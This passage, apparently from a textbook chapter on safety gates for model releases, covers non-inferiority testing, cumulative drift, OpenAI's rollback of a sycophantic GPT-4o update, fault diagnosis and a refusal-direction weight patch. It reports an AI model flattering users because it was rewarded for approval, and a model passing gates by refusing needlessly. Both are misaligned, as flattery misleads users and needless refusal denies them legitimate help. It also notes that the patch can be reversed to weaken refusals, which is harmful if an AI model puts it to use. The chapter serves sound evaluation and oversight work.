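| The test has not detected a rise above the tolerance | 0.8 − 0.73 = 0.07, which is below 1 | Accept |
| The test has ruled out a rise above the tolerance | 0.8 + 0.73 = 1.53, which is above 1 | Do not accept |

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, call the second rule "no detected harm" and the third, a one-sided version of the equivalence test, *non-inferiority*. The second rule favours teams with little data, as does any rule that counts a nonsignificant result as a pass. In one of their calculations, a candidate's score has fallen by 20 points, the gate tolerates a fall of 5, and the standard error is 10. The second rule releases this candidate 56% of the time, and the third less than 0.1%.

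A simulated gate had 32 categories, with 512 test examples in each. One category had declined by 2.2 points, just over the 2-point tolerance. The no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%, and a rule based only on the measured change in 41%.

A team looking for harm has to correct for testing 32 categories at once, which makes real harm easier to miss. A non-inferiority gate doesn't need this correction, because a harmful candidate has to pass the test in the category where it is harmful, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many other categories there are. But good candidates also have to pass all 32 tests, which makes them more likely to be blocked by mistake.

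Testing many candidates requires a correction. When Zhang and colleagues put 100 slightly harmful candidates through the gate, at least one passed and was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error allowance by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A team can avoid the problem by using its development data to choose one candidate and testing only that one.

If the candidate fails, the procedure keeps the old version and ends the attempt. A repaired candidate needs new test data, unless the team planned for repeated testing from the start.

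### How small declines add up

Comparing each candidate only with the previous version lets small rises add up. The table shows this for a tolerance of 0.5 points, ignoring measurement error.

| Cycle | Unsafe answers | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 (passes) | 0.5 (passes) |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 (passes) | 1.0 (blocked) |
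| 5 | 4.5% | 0.5 (passes) | 2.5 (blocked) |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.5 (passes) | 5.0 (blocked) |

Comparing every candidate with the first version blocks the second rise in the rate. A hard limit of 4% alone would have blocked only the fifth rise, after the rate had doubled.

If the model patients are using has improved to 1% unsafe answers, a candidate at 2.5% could still pass a comparison with a fixed reference version, despite being much worse than the current model. The hospital should therefore compare candidates with both the fixed reference and the version in use. It can replace the fixed reference after a real improvement, but this changes the gate and should need the same approval as an override.

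Zhang and colleagues suggest two alternatives, a limit on the total decline and a target for the whole series of releases, but they tested neither. They add that the risk of error accumulates too. A gate with a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate would let through two or three a year if all 52 weekly candidates were just over the limit. Keeping the risk for the whole year at 5% would mean allowing only about 0.1% for each release, which takes far more data.

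### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did well in OpenAI's formal tests, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

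OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. For each, staff usually tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

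The engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran *A/B tests*, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers of the winner, known internally as HH, and came back to it most often. These measures could not reveal the fault, because people tend to like flattery.

OpenAI's experts also talk with each new model before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt that HH was slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The experts therefore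 had only their judgement to weigh against good quantitative results.

OpenAI based its decision on the numbers. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

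That earlier version, GG, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The rollback undid the latest decline but not the one before it, just as a gate that compares each version only with the previous one would.

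### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account promised more:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
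- Some updates go to volunteers before general release.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. On this view, the first and fourth promises matter most. They are also the hardest to check, because OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its models, cover only models it released.

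OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a sycophancy test, on which GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement could reflect adaptation to the scoring method. Early A/B tests on real conversations are better evidence, and they showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

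OpenAI's safety review before releasing the August 2025 version of GPT-5 had no tests for emotional dependence on ChatGPT or for conversations with people who show signs of delusions or mania. OpenAI created these tests in October. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version gave acceptable answers in only 50.7% and 27.3% of cases, respectively, while an updated version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests from cases its models handled badly, so the August figures exaggerate how often the model failed in ordinary use. By the release of GPT-5.1 in November, OpenAI had added both kinds of test to its safety review before release.

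An update in August 2026 shows how OpenAI now handles a failed test. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable answers tripled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the decline as statistically significant. The company released the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

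This is a better reason than the one in April 2025, since the experiments measured the hazard and not only what users liked. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult. But OpenAI again gave users' behaviour more weight than an internal warning, and an outsider would need to know whether it had agreed in advance to allow this. The choice of reference version matters here too, because the three versions before the previous one had scored between 81.6% and 85.2%. A gate that used any of them as its only reference would have recorded an improvement.

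For most other categories, OpenAI applies the no-detected-harm rule, calling the new model comparable to the old one because it found no statistically significant difference. The report has no section on sycophancy, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses that test when deciding on releases.

A model must now pass alignment tests before OpenAI staff can use it internally, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI released Astra knowing that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but judged that gains on other measures made the model safer overall.

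### Finding the cause of a failure

After blocking a version, the team needs to find out which change caused the problem. It usually retrains the candidate several times, leaving out a different change each time, to see when the problem disappears.

This works well if each change has a separate effect. Suppose instead that the hospital has both added corrections that shorten replies and raised the learning rate, and that 5% of the candidate's answers are unsafe. The table gives two invented sets of results.

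| Changes included | Unsafe answers if the changes do harm only together | Unsafe answers if either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Shorter replies only | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Higher learning rate only | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the middle column, removing either change nearly solves the problem, so each appears to be the whole cause. The team can fix the model by dropping one, but would have missed the danger if it had tested the changes only separately, as OpenAI did before combining them. In the last column, removing either change alone makes no difference, so the team might wrongly conclude that both are harmless.

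A team can reliably distinguish these cases only by training a network with every combination of the changes. Two changes require four networks, but ten require 1,024, and each combination may need several seeds. A team with ten changes could start by removing one at a time, then remove pairs that look suspicious. Making fewer changes per cycle is the simplest way to limit the number of training runs needed for diagnosis.

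The accounts of HH differ on this point. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found one cause, the excessive weight on conversations that users had liked. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes may have contributed in combination. If that is right, correcting the weight might have been enough for HH, but the remaining changes could still cause problems when combined with the next new reward.

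### Returning to an old version or retraining

Rolling back is the quickest remedy if the team has kept everything it needs. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* stores the training data, settings and full gate results with each release, and one command returns users to the release the current one was trained from. The hospital would also have to restore the old system prompt and filter, because it tested the old weights with them.

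The immediately preceding version is not always the right one to restore, as GG showed. Before relying on an older version, the team should run it through any tests they have added since. Rolling back also discards useful corrections, such as a new maximum dose.

Sometimes the team can roll back less far, to an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers operating reinforcement learning systems, describes a method that stops a run after its test results decline several times in a row and keeps the best checkpoint.

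Retraining without the harmful change can keep the other improvements, but it takes longer and produces a new candidate that has to pass every check in the gate. Changing the system prompt is much faster. OpenAI used it as a stopgap on the Sunday night and later noted that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

### Patching the weights

A team can also edit the weights directly, without training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes such an edit, designed for organisations that download a fine-tuned model and cannot repeat its safety training.

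They start from the safety-trained model on which the fine-tuned one is based and calculate a refusal direction v for each layer, scaled to length 1. For the weights W of certain parts of that layer, the patch is

change in W = λ × v × (vᵀW)

If the layer's output has a component of 5 along v and λ is 0.2, the patch increases that component to 6 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Because the patch strengthens an existing signal, it has no effect if fine-tuning has reduced the component to zero.

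Calculating the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The team can apply the same patch to every model fine-tuned from the same original, and can remove it later. The table gives average scores for eight variants of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights and four variants of a Qwen model with 27 billion. Higher is better for every score.

| Score | Llama original | Llama variants | Same, patched | Qwen original | Qwen variants | Same, patched |
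|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 |
| Resisting misuse for cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

On harmful requests, both groups ended up safer than the original models. But the larger variants also needlessly refused many more requests and lost some ability, and their average over the four scores fell slightly. Three of the eight Llama variants had a lower overall score after the patch, which the averages don't show.

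The measurements are noisy, since all three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. With a single judge, some of the measured safety gains would have become losses. Han and Takahashi did not test attacks designed to get around the patch, and they calculated the direction from prompts in the same benchmarks they used for scoring. They also warn that anyone can use the patch to weaken refusals by reversing its sign.

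For safety-critical releases, they want teams to measure the model with and without the patch before deciding whether to ship or block it. The hospital has another reason for caution, because a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests would not restore a missing warning about two medicines. The patch could therefore improve a general safety score without fixing the fault.

### The case against strict gates

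Strict gates delay improvements, and the delay can do harm. If the hospital's current model recommends an outdated dose, blocking the candidate that corrects it keeps patients at risk. Zhang and colleagues' procedure always treats the old version as acceptable, because it uses that version's score as the baseline. This protects patients from new faults but not from those the old version already has. The hospital's gate therefore needs a quick route for urgent corrections, such as having the filter give a fixed reply while the full tests run.

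False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose a candidate is exactly as safe as the reference version, and 20 of the 1,000 verdicts change by chance. To rule out a 1-point rise in the failure rate, the hospital can accept at most 11 new failures against 9 improvements. The candidate would pass about 75% of the time, so the hospital would block about a quarter of its harmless updates. With 2,000 prompts and 40 changed verdicts, the pass rate rises to about 92%. Adding prompts is better than weakening the rule, but doctors have to write and judge the extra ones.

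With too little data, a strict gate can block everything. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify updates that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The gate rejected a candidate in all five runs. It allowed accuracy on each digit to fall by up to 3 points, but its margin of error was about 41 points because there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Even a candidate with the same measured accuracy as the old network would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass. Their method assumes very little about the data, and a more precise test would need fewer images. The hospital can do this calculation before it adopts a gate, and if no realistic candidate could pass, it should enlarge the suite or merge some categories.

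A version could pass a strict safety gate by refusing needlessly. The limit on refused harmless questions prevents this, as long as the team enforces it as firmly as the other limits. OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's safe handling of harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that the model improved on both.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that stricter gates slow down useful updates and recommends making gates stricter where mistakes can do more damage. The hospital could release a new version for appointment letters after the automatic tests alone, but require the full gate for questions about medicines. The survey also recommends releasing in stages. The candidate first answers real questions without anyone seeing the answers, then serves a small share of users. The system returns to the old version if a safety measure crosses a preset limit.

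Staged release helps only if the team measures the right thing and collects enough conversations. OpenAI first tried HH on a small number of users and counted their approval in its favour. By the 3/n rule, 200 conversations without an unsafe answer rule out only unsafe-answer rates above 1.5%, so a trial of that size cannot replace the chest pain tests.
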